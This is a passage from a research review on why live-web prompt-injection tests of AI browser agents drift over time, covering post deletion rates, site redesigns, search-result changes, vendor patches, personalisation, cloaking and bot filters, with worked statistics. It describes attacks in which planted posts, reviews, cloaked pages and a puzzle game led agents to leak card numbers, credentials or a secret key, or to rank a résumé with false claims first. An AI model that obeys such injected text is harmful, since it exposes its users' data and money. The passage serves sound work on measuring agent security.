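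Wording also affects how long injected text stays up. Zhang, who studied the poisoning of research agents, told 404 Media that moderators would struggle to tell a planted restaurant recommendation from a real one. Plausible falsehoods can last for years. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undiscovered for over a decade. An injection may stand out more than a false recommendation because it has to tell the agent to do something, but some injections look like ordinary advice, as the visitor comments on City-Explorer did.

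Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long poisoned posts stay up before moderators delete them. They point out that a post can affect an agent that relies on a search engine only if it stays up long enough for the search engine to index it.

If a moderator deletes a post after a search engine has indexed it, the search engine may keep showing an extract from the post until it updates its index. An agent could then read the injection in the extract, even though a check of the page would record it as missing.

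### When a forum changes its rules

Published figures for how long injected text lasts also go out of date when moderators change their policies. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy (PPC Land, *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers*, 2026). According to the moderators, companies selling these products had been filling the forum with disguised promotion so that chatbots would repeat it (Koebler, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, 404 Media, 2026). The moderators also complained about a flood of AI-generated material.

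Zhang and colleagues write that several online communities reported being targeted, and changed their moderation, after an early version of the paper became public. They say the supplement forum's change followed publicity about their work, citing Koebler's article of 3 June. That link is doubtful because 404 Media did not cover the paper until 15 June, more than two weeks after the ban, and the moderators blamed the companies' spam. The moderators could have seen an early draft, but the published evidence doesn't establish that the paper influenced them.

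Whatever its cause, the ban would affect any later test. In April, a researcher could have planted an injection in a new post about peptides without breaking this rule. By June, the same post would have broken it because of its subject, even if no moderator noticed the injection.

Publishing a test could easily have a similar effect. Li and colleagues' paper gives the name of their invented refrigerator, so a moderator who read it could add that name to a filter. The filter would then block the same posts if someone repeated the experiment. If the new study counted every attempted run, including those whose posts were blocked, a newer agent would appear safer than the one Li and colleagues tested.

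### How many runs would still meet the text?

Suppose researchers plant 100 posts at the same time, and half of the remaining posts disappear every 24 hours. They space 100 runs evenly over a week and send the agent to a different post each time. On the first run, the agent will almost certainly find the injected text. The chance falls to one in two after one day, one in four after two days, and one in 128 by the end of the week.

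The average chance over the whole week is

share of runs that find the text = (1 − 2^(−T/h)) × h / (T × ln 2)

where h is the half-life of the posts, T is the length of the experiment in the same units, and ln 2 is about 0.693. With a half-life of 24 hours and an experiment lasting 168 hours, the answer is 0.20. Only about 20 of the 100 runs would find the injection still on the page, even if every agent navigated perfectly and no site blocked it.

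| Time for half the posts to disappear | Posts left after a week | Runs out of 100 that find the text |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Under 0.1% | 5 |
| 24 hours | 0.8% | 20 |
| 3 days | 20% | 50 |
| 7 days | 50% | 72 |

The timing of the runs makes a large difference. With the same 24-hour half-life, the text would still be on the page for about 72 of the 100 runs if the researchers completed them all on the first day. If they spread the runs over the week but tested one model in the first half and another in the second, the text would be there for about 19 of the first model's 50 runs and only about two of the second's. The second model would therefore look far more resistant.

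Using a single post for all 100 runs makes the result less predictable. The average is still 20, but once that post is deleted, no later run can find it. The post has a 50% chance of disappearing on the first day, in which case at most about 14 runs can find it, and a less than 1% chance of lasting the full week.

These calculations assume that a post that is still up is as likely to disappear on its sixth day as on its first. The Reddit studies suggest otherwise, because moderators make most removals within a post's first few days. If half the posts disappeared at an even pace during the first 24 hours and the rest stayed up all week, about 54 of the 100 runs would find the text, compared with 20 under the steady rate. Half the posts are gone after a day in both cases, so a researcher planning a week of runs also needs to know how long the other half stay up.

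## Why does the same test give a different result months later?

Suppose the hostile post about Air Jordans stays up, and six months later researchers repeat the test with a newer agent, which doesn't reveal the card number. Before crediting the new model, they would have to consider four things that change over time: the page and its layout, the facts and dates the task relies on, the search results that lead to the page, and the agent itself, which its maker may have updated or patched.

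Researchers rarely repeat an injection test on the live web, so the best measurements come from benchmarks of ordinary tasks, such as finding a recipe or a hotel. These benchmarks show how quickly a fixed test goes out of date as live websites change, but not how often those changes stop an injection.

### How quickly live tests go stale

Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on 137 websites, came out in 2023. About a year later, Pan, Kong and colleagues (*WebCanvas*, 2024) checked 780 of its tasks and found that 96 (12%) no longer worked on the live sites. They had left out tasks that mentioned particular dates or times, so the failure rate for the whole collection was probably higher. They kept 542 tasks for their own benchmark and had to repair 18 of them within three months.

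*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% either no longer worked or had a recorded solution that no longer matched the site. A task with an outdated solution may still be possible. If a shop moves its checkout button, the recorded clicks stop working, but a customer can still buy shoes. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the finding when it says that nearly half of the tasks became outdated within two years.

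*PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark of agents that adapt to a user's browsing history, tries to separate the two cases. Its software first replays recorded clicks on the live site. If fewer than three replays reach the right page, a strong AI model tries the task with a full description of what to look for. If the model succeeds, the site has changed but the task is still possible.

The same distinction applies to injections. If a shop moves its reviews behind a tab, any agent that opens the tab can still read the hostile review, but the test can't continue if the shop stops publishing reviews.

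### The same website in six designs

On a live site, the design, content and access rules can all change at once, so it is hard to tell how a redesign alone affects an agent. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) isolated the redesign by building their own websites: an encyclopedia styled after Wikipedia, a news site styled after the BBC's, and a shop with about 1.18 million real Amazon products. Each site has six versions. Five imitate designs from different periods between about 2000 and 2025, which the researchers recreated with the help of the Internet Archive. The sixth is a plain modern design or, for the shop, the interface of an earlier research benchmark.

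All six versions of a site use the same articles or products, and the agents get the same 231 goals in each version, which makes 1,386 tasks. Only the design, the underlying code and the steps needed to use the site differ. In the oldest version of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and long articles have no table of contents. On the 2024 news site, an agent has to click an icon before it can type a search. The 2025 shop interrupts visitors with pop-up advertisements.

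The table shows the percentage of tasks that two open models completed in each version, averaged over three runs. Qwen-3 VL 8B worked either from the page's HTML or from screenshots with labels on the buttons and links. The figures for Gemma-3 12B are for labelled screenshots only.

| Version | Qwen, HTML | Qwen, labelled screenshots | Gemma, labelled screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 27.8 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
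| 2 | 23.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 22.6 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.8 |
| 5 (newest) | 20.4 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| 6 (plain) | 27.2 | 21.0 | 14.5 |

Qwen's success rate varied by 18.8 percentage points between versions with screenshots but only 7.4 with HTML, probably because a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its code. The redesigns also changed which agent looked better. The two agents' overall averages were almost equal, but Gemma beat Qwen on the three oldest designs and lost to it on the other three.

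Training an agent on one design can make it more fragile when the design changes. After Ishmam and Marino trained a smaller text-reading model, Qwen-3 4B, only on the oldest version, it completed 23.0% of tasks there but 9.7% on the newest historical version. Pan and colleagues saw something similar on real sites: MindAct, a model trained on the saved Mind2Web pages, did better than GPT-4 on those pages but worse on the live web a year later. That comparison is weaker evidence than the *TimeWarp* experiment because it covered only 40 tasks and used different scoring for saved and live pages.

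Human volunteers scored 97.1% on every version, which Ishmam and Marino take as a sign that the redesigns did not make the goals harder. But the volunteers first did each task in one randomly chosen version and repeated only some of the tasks in all six, so the identical scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

The paper's measure of reversals between versions is also hard to interpret. For 75.3% of goals, untrained Qwen-3 4B succeeded in at least one version and failed in at least one other. Ishmam and Marino attribute such reversals to the version, but an agent with a one-in-five chance of success on every attempt, close to this model's average, would show them on about 74% of goals by luck alone. The average success rates in the table are better evidence that design matters.

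The agents were also weak. Without extra training, each completed less than a third of the tasks on every version, and stronger commercial agents may cope better with a redesign. None of the three sites is a forum, and Ishmam and Marino would like to add social media sites such as Reddit.

They give three reasons for not using the live web. Large redesigns take years, so researchers would have to keep repeating the experiment. The content changes too, which can make the expected answers wrong and the results impossible to reproduce. CAPTCHAs and other bot checks also interfere. The Internet Archive's saved pages were no substitute, because links to unarchived pages lead to errors and the Archive limits how fast anyone can load its pages.

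### How a new layout hides an injection

*TimeWarp* contains no injections, but it shows how a redesign could affect one. An agent that can't find the search box won't open the page with the hostile text. If it does open the page, the text may no longer fit into its input. In the shop, the average accessibility tree, or page outline, ranges from 769 tokens (short pieces of text, often about four characters each) in the plainest version to 3,069 in the newest. Saban's agents received at most 4,000 characters of each page, so the shortest outline would roughly fit, while the longest would be about three times too long. An injection near the end of the page could then be cut from the input even though its wording hadn't changed.

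New comments can push a hostile reply out of the agent's input in the same way, even if the forum's design doesn't change. An agent working from screenshots would have to scroll down to see the reply, and might find the answer to its task before it gets that far.

A redesign can also make an attack more successful. If a shop starts showing its latest reviews above the product description, more agents will read a hostile review that used to be at the bottom.

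### Dates that pass and answers that change

WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark from 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *Emergence WebVoyager* reports that over 75 of the tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. One task is to find a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024. Other tasks, such as finding a locksmith who is open now, depend on the time of day.

Researchers have updated the dates in different ways. One team added eight months, while *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents that learn reusable skills, moved the dates of 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years. Many others don't explain what they did. How far ahead the new date is can affect the difficulty, because some calendars make the agent click through one month at a time. *Emergence WebVoyager* instead sets dates a fixed number of days after the test begins, so the Bali trip always starts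 20 days later.

Researchers also disagree about which tasks to drop. *RMSWeb* (2026), a study of how to train web agents, leaves out 55 WebVoyager tasks as outdated and impossible to fix by changing their dates. It bases its list on one from the makers of Browser Use, who also removed 55 tasks. According to *Emergence WebVoyager*, many of the tasks Browser Use removed were merely difficult.

These choices can change a score. In *Back to Basics*, the same agent completed 60.3% of all 643 tasks, but 69.2% of the 536 left after the researchers removed outdated tasks, impossible ones and those on sites that blocked their network. The difference of almost nine points came entirely from the task list, so comparing the second figure with another team's result on the full set would be misleading.

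Correct answers go out of date as well. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a contest for finding information on live websites. Han developed it on 100 public tasks from a benchmark published the same year. In 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as measuring a gas's warming effect over 100 years rather than 20. The definitions may have differed from the start, so fewer than 13 answers may have gone out of date. Han suggests storing a dated screenshot of the evidence with each answer, so that later researchers can tell an outdated answer from a difference in definition.

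An outdated answer matters less in an injection test, which usually checks whether the attacker achieved their goal rather than whether the agent answered the user correctly. An expired date can still ruin the test. If the user asks for a hotel room for January 2024, the site will show no offers, so the agent has no reason to open the listing that contains the hostile review, and the run counts as a failed attack. The injection can expire too. In December, an agent might ignore a post promising a discount until 30 June simply because the date has passed.

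### Pages that drop out of search

An agent that starts with a search engine depends on results that the experimenters don't control. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated the same queries and compared the links. The overlap was 45% for ordinary search results and 18% for Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above them. Overlap here means the number of links in both lists divided by the number of distinct links across the two. If the two lists were equally long, about 62% of the links in the first list would have reappeared for ordinary results, and about 31% for AI Overviews.

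The sources that AI search engines cite can change overnight. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found an average overlap of 34–42% between one day's sources and the next day's. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the pages cited on 5 and 6 June for 41 combinations of question and search engine, and found an average turnover of 67%.

Much of this overnight change may be random, because an AI search engine can give different sources when asked the same question twice in a row. To test whether results also drift over longer periods, Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked three engines 651 questions about US home internet every day from late June to late September 2026. They split the 90 days into two-week periods and measured how much of the variation in citations among pages of the same website was shared by two periods.

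| Engine | Shared after two weeks | Shared after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

Within a single period, 63–67% of the variation was repeatable, so chance explains only part of the later decline. Perplexity's figures are the least informative because it cited no source in 96% of its answers. Chen and Koudas attribute the drift to the engines writing new search queries for every answer. The drift can therefore occur even if the cited pages stay the same. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had found, so a page that drops out of that search also drops out of the answer.

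Suppose an agent's search leads it to a thread containing a malicious post in half of all runs in June but only a tenth in September. If the agent obeys the post in 60% of the runs that reach it in both months, the attack success rate over all runs falls from 30% to 6%.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that search results differed more as the time between searches grew, but changed least for queries that always brought up Google's warning about low-quality results. Results for Li and colleagues' made-up refrigerator, which has almost no competing pages, might be similarly stable. If so, we would learn little by repeating their test about how long an agent can find a hostile thread about Air Jordans.

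### Patches and updates

Security researchers usually report a successful attack to the companies whose products they tested, and the companies then change the products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, June 2026) describes an attack by the security company LayerX. A web page drew the AI agent into a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers, then told it to copy login credentials from the user's GitHub repository as the next move. The attack worked on all six AI browsers and extensions that LayerX tried.

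According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, but Anthropic's patch for its Claude extension failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies did not reply. If someone tested the same page again after these responses, Atlas might resist the injection while Comet still leaked the credentials. This would show which company had acted on the report, but not which model was better at resisting injections in general.

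A patch may stop only the attack that prompted it, or close variants. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this in Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023 and 2024. Players wrote instructions telling an AI model to guard a virtual bank account, and tried to break into other players' accounts by sending text to the models guarding them. After a player who had been robbed changed the instructions, attacks with wording similar to the successful one became 24.5 percentage points less effective against that player, relative to other defenders. This comparison helps rule out a general decline in those attacks. The game used old models, and attackers typed directly to them, so the size of the effect may not carry over to browser agents.

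Reusing old injection wording can give misleading results, as Chen and colleagues show in *BrowseSafe++*. They tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with the original injections and then with versions that an automated attacker revised in response to the agent, up to a total of 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. After revision, attacks succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and 78.81% to 95.41% against the other agents. Some of the increase comes from the extra attempts, but the order of the agents also changed. GPT-5.5 had a lower attack success rate than Sonnet 5 with the original wording (0.49% against 2.05%), but about twice Sonnet 5's rate after revision.

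Repeating an old injection word for word tests whether that text still works. To find out whether the agent has become more resistant, researchers also need new attacks of similar strength, but adding them changes the test.

An agent can also change while its model stays the same. Han entered four versions of the WebFovea agent in the contest between 29 August and 2 September 2026, all using Claude Opus 4.6. The score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100, though luck on live sites may explain part of this. Han changed only the software that turns the model's decisions into clicks and reports the results back. In an earlier version, a scaling error made every click land at three-quarters of the intended coordinates. A version that fixed this and some smaller problems completed 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8.

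A hijacked agent that misclicks would try to submit a card number to the attacker but miss the button. If its makers fixed the clicking, the attack success rate would go up, even though the model was no more likely to follow the attacker's instructions. Researchers who want to compare results later therefore need to record the version of the whole product as well as the name of the model.

### Running the old agent again

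Suppose an agent falls for an injection in 40 of 100 runs in March, and its successor falls for the same injection in 10 of 100 runs in September. The 30-point drop combines the effects of everything that changed in between. To isolate the new agent's effect, researchers have to run the old agent again in September, ideally alternating the two so that both get the same pages and search results.

If the old agent still fails in 38 runs, the new one is clearly safer under September's conditions. If the old agent now fails in only 12 runs, something other than the new agent caused most of the drop, perhaps the post slipping down the page. The remaining difference of two runs could easily be chance. For ordinary tasks, *RMSWeb* likewise runs all its models within the same period because scores can drift as sites change.

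Even this comparison doesn't prove that the new model is better at recognising injections. The new agent's search queries may lead it to the hostile post less often, or its maker may have added a filter outside the model. Running both agents at the same time removes the effect of the test date, but the researchers still have to record how often each agent encountered the text.

Researchers often can't run the old agent. MultiOn's maker withdrew it midway through Li and colleagues' study, and companies update browser products without offering the previous version. Software developers may still have access to an old model after the browser switches to a newer one, but running it in different software does not recreate the original agent. Ishmam and Marino warn that the exact versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 they used to produce training examples and check answers may also become unavailable.

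Without the old agent, the researchers can report that the result changed, but not how much of the change came from the model. An open model that they can download and keep partly solves this problem. If they run it in exactly the same software in March and September and its result changes by more than chance would explain, something outside the agent has probably changed. They can't simply subtract that change from the commercial agent's result, though, because agents react differently to the same redesign. Between the third and fourth designs in *TimeWarp*, Qwen's success rate with labelled screenshots rose by 13.6 points and Gemma's by 4.5.

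## Do all visitors see the same page?

Running two agents on the same day stops web drift from favouring either of them, but they may still get different pages because many websites assemble a page separately for each visitor. Two people who open the same forum thread in the same second may see the comments in a different order, different advertisements, and a cookie banner on only one screen. In an injection test, any of these differences can determine whether the agent reads the hostile text.

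### What a site changes for each visitor

A site can estimate a visitor's location from their network address and adapt the page to it. *Emergence WebVoyager* notes that, among the sites in the older WebVoyager benchmark, ESPN may show or hide a sport such as NHL ice hockey on its homepage depending on the region, Amazon changes the language, and visitors in the EU get cookie consent banners that others don't. The same task can therefore take more steps in one country than in another. A hostile review in English would also stand out more to an agent if the rest of the page were in German.

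Readers often can't tell where a test was run. *Emergence WebVoyager* lists eleven published WebVoyager results, with success rates on ordinary tasks from 44% to 90.5%. Two came from India and one from the United States, and the other eight were published without a location. Web researchers had this problem before browser agents existed. In *Reproducibility and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies*, Demir, Große-Kampmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 117 papers from 2016 to 2021 and found that many left out details needed to repeat the work. They include location among 18 things to report. They also loaded 4.5 million pages with 24 browser setups, and the number of trackers they identified varied by up to 25% between setups.

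Naming the researchers' own city may not be enough, because some agents run on their maker's computers and visit sites from there. An agent's browser can also report misleading settings. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded what seven agents revealed to a test website. Manus, a cloud agent, reported Coordinated Universal Time as its time zone. Four agents running on a Mac reported Los Angeles time, but Skyvern, an open-source agent on the same Mac, reported New York time and a larger screen. A site that adapts its layout or the opening hours it shows to these settings would send Skyvern a different page from the other four.

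When a person logs in, the site may fill their recommendation feed based on the communities they follow, their past purchases and the posts they have clicked on. It may also save their preference for seeing the newest comments first, while other visitors see the most popular ones first. Cookies can carry some history between visits even without a login, so an agent's second run may get a different page from its first.

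Some differences come from deliberate experiments. In an A/B test, a site randomly assigns visitors to different versions of a page and compares how the visitors behave. A shop might show reviews immediately to half its visitors and put them behind a button for the rest. The site usually stores the assignment in a cookie so each visitor keeps seeing the same version.

Advertisements vary more, because an advertising company may choose a new one every time the page loads. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that text in embedded frames, where many advertisements appear, reaches several commercial agents. A hostile advertisement could therefore appear in the agent's input in one run but not the next, even if nothing else on the page changed.

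### How much do the pages differ?

The largest comparisons come from researchers who study online tracking and security, and most are older than today's browser agents. For *On the Similarity of Web Measurements Under Different Experimental Setups*, Demir, Hörnemann and colleagues (2023) loaded over 350,000 pages on nearly 25,000 sites with five Firefox setups, all in Germany. One setup used an older version of Firefox, one did not simulate keystrokes, one ran without a visible window, and the other two were identical. All five started visiting each site at the same time, but each then went through the pages at its own pace.

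On average, 52% of the elements on a page loaded in all five setups, while 24% loaded in only one. Even the two identical setups could get noticeably different results by chance.

These percentages count page elements, including images, scripts and invisible trackers, so they don't show that a quarter of the readable text changed. Much of the variation came from frames and third-party material, and a forum's comments probably vary less than its advertisements. However, the researchers compared only pages that all five setups had loaded, which excluded about a third of them. The percentages therefore leave out the most extreme difference, where one visitor gets the page and another gets nothing.

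The visitor's network also matters, though perhaps less than expected. In April 2019, Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues visited 5,000 popular sites from a university, a home, an Amazon data centre and the anonymity network Tor for *The Blind Men and the Internet* (2019). The four visits to each site almost always began within one second of each other. Tor performed badly, but the researchers saw no dramatic differences among the other three. However, some third-party content consistently failed to appear for the visitor in the data centre. If advertisers still withhold advertisements from data-centre addresses, an agent in the cloud will miss some that reach an agent on a home computer.

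A more recent study, *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026), compares agents directly with people and with a conventional crawler, a program that follows fixed rules. The researchers ran two agents on 2,000 popular sites, then sent the crawler to the same addresses. They also recorded 26 people browsing some of the sites. The agent built with Browser Use encountered trackers from an average of 6.0 organisations per page, compared with 4.0 for the crawler. The other agent encountered trackers from about 1.7 times as many organisations as the crawler did.

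Cookie banners explain part of this gap. In a separate run on 445 sites, the Browser Use agent clicked an explicit "accept" button 201 times and rejected cookies once. Its instructions were to dismiss anything blocking the page, and accepting is often the easiest way to do that. In the ten seconds after a confirmed consent click, the page loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, mostly related to advertising, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click. An agent that accepts cookies may therefore be more likely to meet a hostile advertisement than one that rejects them, even if both are equally good at resisting injections.

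Only 48–49% of the organisations whose trackers the agents recorded also appeared in people's visits to the same pages. One reason is that people left sooner, typically after 7 seconds, compared with 27 for Browser Use. When Sakib and colleagues ignored everything that loaded after the person would have left, Browser Use no longer recorded more organisations than people did, although the second agent still recorded 1.28 times as many.

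Some of the mismatch may come from changes to the websites over time, because the agents made most of their visits weeks before the people did. Trackers are also only a rough guide to the text a visitor sees. But the pattern would plausibly be the same for an advertisement that takes 15 seconds to appear, because a slow agent would still be on the page after most people had left.

### Pages that only agents receive

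Cloaking is much older than AI agents. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017) describes sites that showed harmless pages to search engines and security companies, and scams to everyone else. The sites recognised visitors by the browser's name, the network address, the link the visitor had followed, or how the browser ran a script. Some sites changed the page when the same visitor came back, so even a presence check made with the agent's own browser could get a different page because it was the second visit.

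AI agents give a site similar clues. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports that details of the network connection, the page request and the browser, when combined, distinguished all six tested agents from people and from one another. Wang and colleagues compared their seven agents with 56 students. Browser properties alone scored only about 0.82 out of 1 at identifying the visitor, partly because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use looked identical on a Mac. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements identified visitors almost perfectly. For example, several agents pasted text or filled in a field without pressing any keys.

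A site can't observe how a visitor types until it has sent a page to type into. A hostile site that used behaviour to identify agents would therefore have to send an ordinary first page and save the injection for a later one. The students also used their own computers, and the variety of machines may have made people easier to distinguish from agents than they would be elsewhere.

Two demonstrations in 2025 used cloaking. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built an internal website that showed people a normal page of software documentation. When the server detected an agent, it sent a page with instructions for the agent to prove its identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all running in the coding tool Cursor. Zychlinski doesn't say how many times he ran it. The attack might have worked just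 as well if every visitor had received the hostile page, but with cloaking, a user who opens the page to check it finds nothing wrong.

*OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test in which the security company SPLX had OpenAI's Atlas browser score five fictional job candidates. The server gave AI visitors an embellished résumé for one of them, Natalie Carter, and Atlas ranked her first with 88 out of 100. When SPLX supplied the résumés that people would see, she scored 26 and came last. The second set came as downloaded files, which might have affected the scoring, but the other four candidates got the same scores both times, so the embellished résumé probably caused the difference.

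That résumé contained false claims but no instructions, so it was not a prompt injection, although a server could deliver an injection in the same way. The trick worked because the visitor identified itself as an AI product when it requested the page. Wang and colleagues point out that many browser agents use an ordinary Chromium browser and send the same identification as a person's browser would. A site would need subtler clues to recognise these agents.

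Neither demonstration measures how many real sites do this, and an ordinary crawl of the web can't either. Khodayari and colleagues, who looked for injections in the Common Crawl archive, warn that a malicious site could send its injection only to particular AI agents and a harmless page to Common Crawl. Their count of injections on the public web therefore misses any that site owners cloaked this way. Zychlinski suggests a large-scale search with crawlers designed to expose cloaking.

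Cloaking can make a presence check wrong in two ways. If a site shows the injection only to agents, a check with an ordinary browser will report it missing even though the agent sees it. If a site hides the comments from agents to prevent scraping, the same check will find an injection that the agent never sees.

### When the test account sees less than users do, or more

Personalisation can hide an injection from the account that researchers use to test it. Suppose they post a hostile thread in a forum for trainer collectors, create a new account for the agent, and ask it to search the account's feed for a good deal on Air Jordans. Collectors who follow the forum might see the thread near the top of their feeds. The new account follows nothing, so the site fills its feed with posts that are popular across the site. The attack could fail in every run because the agent never sees the thread,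 while collectors, the people most likely to give an agent this task, remain exposed.

A new account can also make an injection easier to find than it is for real users. An established user's feed draws on years of subscriptions, so the hostile thread is easier to miss. If the researchers subscribe the new account only to the trainer forum, so that the agent has something relevant to read, the thread may be one of the few posts in the feed.

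Direct links exaggerate exposure even more. Suppose the hostile comment is 150th of 200 when the site sorts by popularity, and the agent reads only the first 50. Suppose also that one user in ten sorts by newest first, which puts the hostile comment at the top. If the agent obeys the comment in 60% of the runs where it reads it, the attack will succeed for about 6% of users who send an agent to that thread. Researchers who give the agent a direct link to the comment will measure 60%. Li and colleagues started their trials on the hostile Reddit post, which exaggerated exposure in the same way.

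The 60% is still useful as a conditional ASR. To estimate the danger to ordinary forum users, though, the researchers would need accounts with histories, locations and settings like those users', which also vary from person to person.

### Which differences average out?

If a site chooses advertisements at random for every visit, only some runs will include a hostile advertisement. With enough runs, the share that include it will be close to the true average across visits. But more runs help only if the site chooses again each time.

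Suppose a shop is testing two versions of its product page. Half its visitors see the reviews immediately, and the other half have to press a button to see them, which the agent being tested never does. The agent obeys a hostile review in 60% of the runs in which it reads it, so the attack success rate averaged across both versions is 30%. If the researchers keep the same browser profile and cookies for every run, the shop assigns a version only once. The measured rate will then be close to either 60% or zero, however many runs they make.

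With *k* separate profiles and *n* runs in total, divided equally among the profiles, the typical error (the standard deviation) is

typical error = √(0.09/*k* + 0.12/*n*)

The first term comes from the shop's choice of version, and the second from the agent's inconsistency when it does read the review.

| Browser profiles | Runs with each | Total runs | Typical error around the true 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
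| 1 | 100 | 100 | 30 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5 points |

Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 1,000 with one profile barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 100 runs over 100 profiles reduces it to a sixth.

Even tests from separate accounts may not be independent. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, reports that these agents reuse a processed copy of a page across different users' accounts. Ten accounts could therefore all receive the same copy, made before the testers added the injection or after a moderator removed it. A model can also respond differently to the same copy from one run to the next, so different answers don't prove that the agent fetched the page again.

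New profiles don't help when the site consistently treats two agents differently. *Understanding Quality of Experiences on Different Mobile Browsers* (2017) compared Chrome and Firefox on phones, using more than 1,000 visits to each of 337 pages. Up to 90% of the pages differed between the two browsers in the number or total size of the files they loaded. Chance is unlikely to explain most of these differences, although with so many visits a statistical test can detect differences too small to matter.

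Suppose that two agents are equally easy to hijack, and each obeys the hostile review in 60% of the runs where it reads the review. The shop adapts its layout to the screen size each browser reports, so one agent reads the review in 90% of its runs and the other in 45%. Their attack success rates over all runs will be about 54% and 27%. With 100 runs each, the margin of error on that 27-point gap is about 13 points. With 10,000 runs each, it shrinks to about 1.3 points, and the researchers will be far more confident in the false conclusion that the second agent resists injections better.

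The gap between the two products is real for a shopper choosing between them, as long as shops keep treating them this way. It could disappear immediately if the second agent's maker changed its browser window size.

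## How often do CAPTCHAs and bot filters stop an agent first?

A site that can tell agents from people can also block the agents. Published block rates range from about 3% of visits to popular homepages to 93% of attempts on one dictionary site. Most of the evidence comes from tests of ordinary tasks, because none of the live injection tests reported how many runs were stopped by bot checks.

### What a bot filter looks at and what it does

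A bot filter is software that estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. Some sites run their own, while others use one provided by a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that delivers pages to visitors for many sites. A change to that company's filter can therefore affect many sites at once.

Filters use much the same evidence as cloaking: the visitor's network address, browser properties, behaviour and request headers. Headers accompany each page request and usually name the browser or product. The address suggests whether the visitor is connecting from a home or a data centre, and lets the site count recent requests from the same place. Han notes that anti-bot systems also look for clicks that come from a script inside the page.

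A filter that detects bots by their behaviour may block an agent only after it has started to obey the injection, so the test can miss the hijacking.

A filter that flags a visitor as a possible bot can refuse the request, usually with an error page. It can issue a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, a button to press and hold, or an automatic check that makes the visitor wait. It can limit how many pages the visitor opens per minute, so an agent with a time limit may run out of time before it reaches the injection. Or it can serve a reduced page, such as an article without its comments. An error page or a CAPTCHA is easy to spot in a recording of the run, but a visit to a page with its comments removed looks normal.

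### A single visit to a homepage

To test a defence against injections, Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, sampled real pages from the 50,000 most popular websites. The sample included up to 100 sites in each of fifteen categories, such as news, health and shopping. In September 2026, an automated Chromium browser opened each site's landing page and retried once if the page failed to load or showed a bot challenge.

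Of the 1,386 pages, 45 (3.2%) served a block or challenge, 65 (4.7%) failed to load, and six (0.4%) stalled for more than five minutes. That left 1,270 pages for the study.

The 3.2% covers only the blocks that the crawler could recognise. Some of the 65 load failures may also have been blocks, because a filter can silently drop a connection. If every failure and stall were a block, the share would be 8.4%. Reduced pages could raise it further, since the crawler would have counted them as loaded.

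Han had more trouble and couldn't reach 16 of the 100 websites in the public tasks used to develop the WebFovea agent. Han doesn't say how many were bot blocks. Some sites may have been offline or closed to visitors from certain countries, and the benchmark covers sites in many languages. The contest's organisers ran the official tests on their own computers, with different tasks, so the 16% applies only to Han's connection at the time.

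### The tasks that *Back to Basics* removed

*Back to Basics* describes in unusual detail the tasks its team lost to bot filters. It tested small web agents on two benchmarks that use live sites, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, the second of which has 300 tasks on 136 sites. The team removed outdated tasks and those it considered impossible to complete from its network. It never solved a CAPTCHA or tried to get past a bot check.

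They removed 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, but only 43 because of blocking. All 43 were on Cambridge Dictionary, which showed a Cloudflare check on nearly every visit. In two runs of the whole benchmark, the agent ended 93% of its 86 attempts on that site by reporting the check, compared with at most 2.4% on each of the other 14 sites. Of the other removed tasks, two other teams had already dropped 48 as impossible, and 16 had outdated wording.

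Those two teams had kept all 43 dictionary tasks. Their agents may have opened the site without trouble from their own networks, or their published scores may include failures that a bot filter caused.

The agent's score rose from 60.3% to 69.2% with these removals, but blocking explains less than half of that rise. The agent failed to report the check in at most six of its attempts on Cambridge Dictionary. If the judge marked all the other attempts there as failures, removing only the dictionary tasks would have raised the score to about 64% or 65%, a gain of three or four points out of almost nine.

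For Online-Mind2Web, the researchers removed a site if at least half of the attempts on it across two full runs ended with the agent reporting a block, a CAPTCHA or a similar check. Nine sites with 20 tasks met this rule.

| Site | Tasks | Attempts that ended at a bot check |
|---|---|---|
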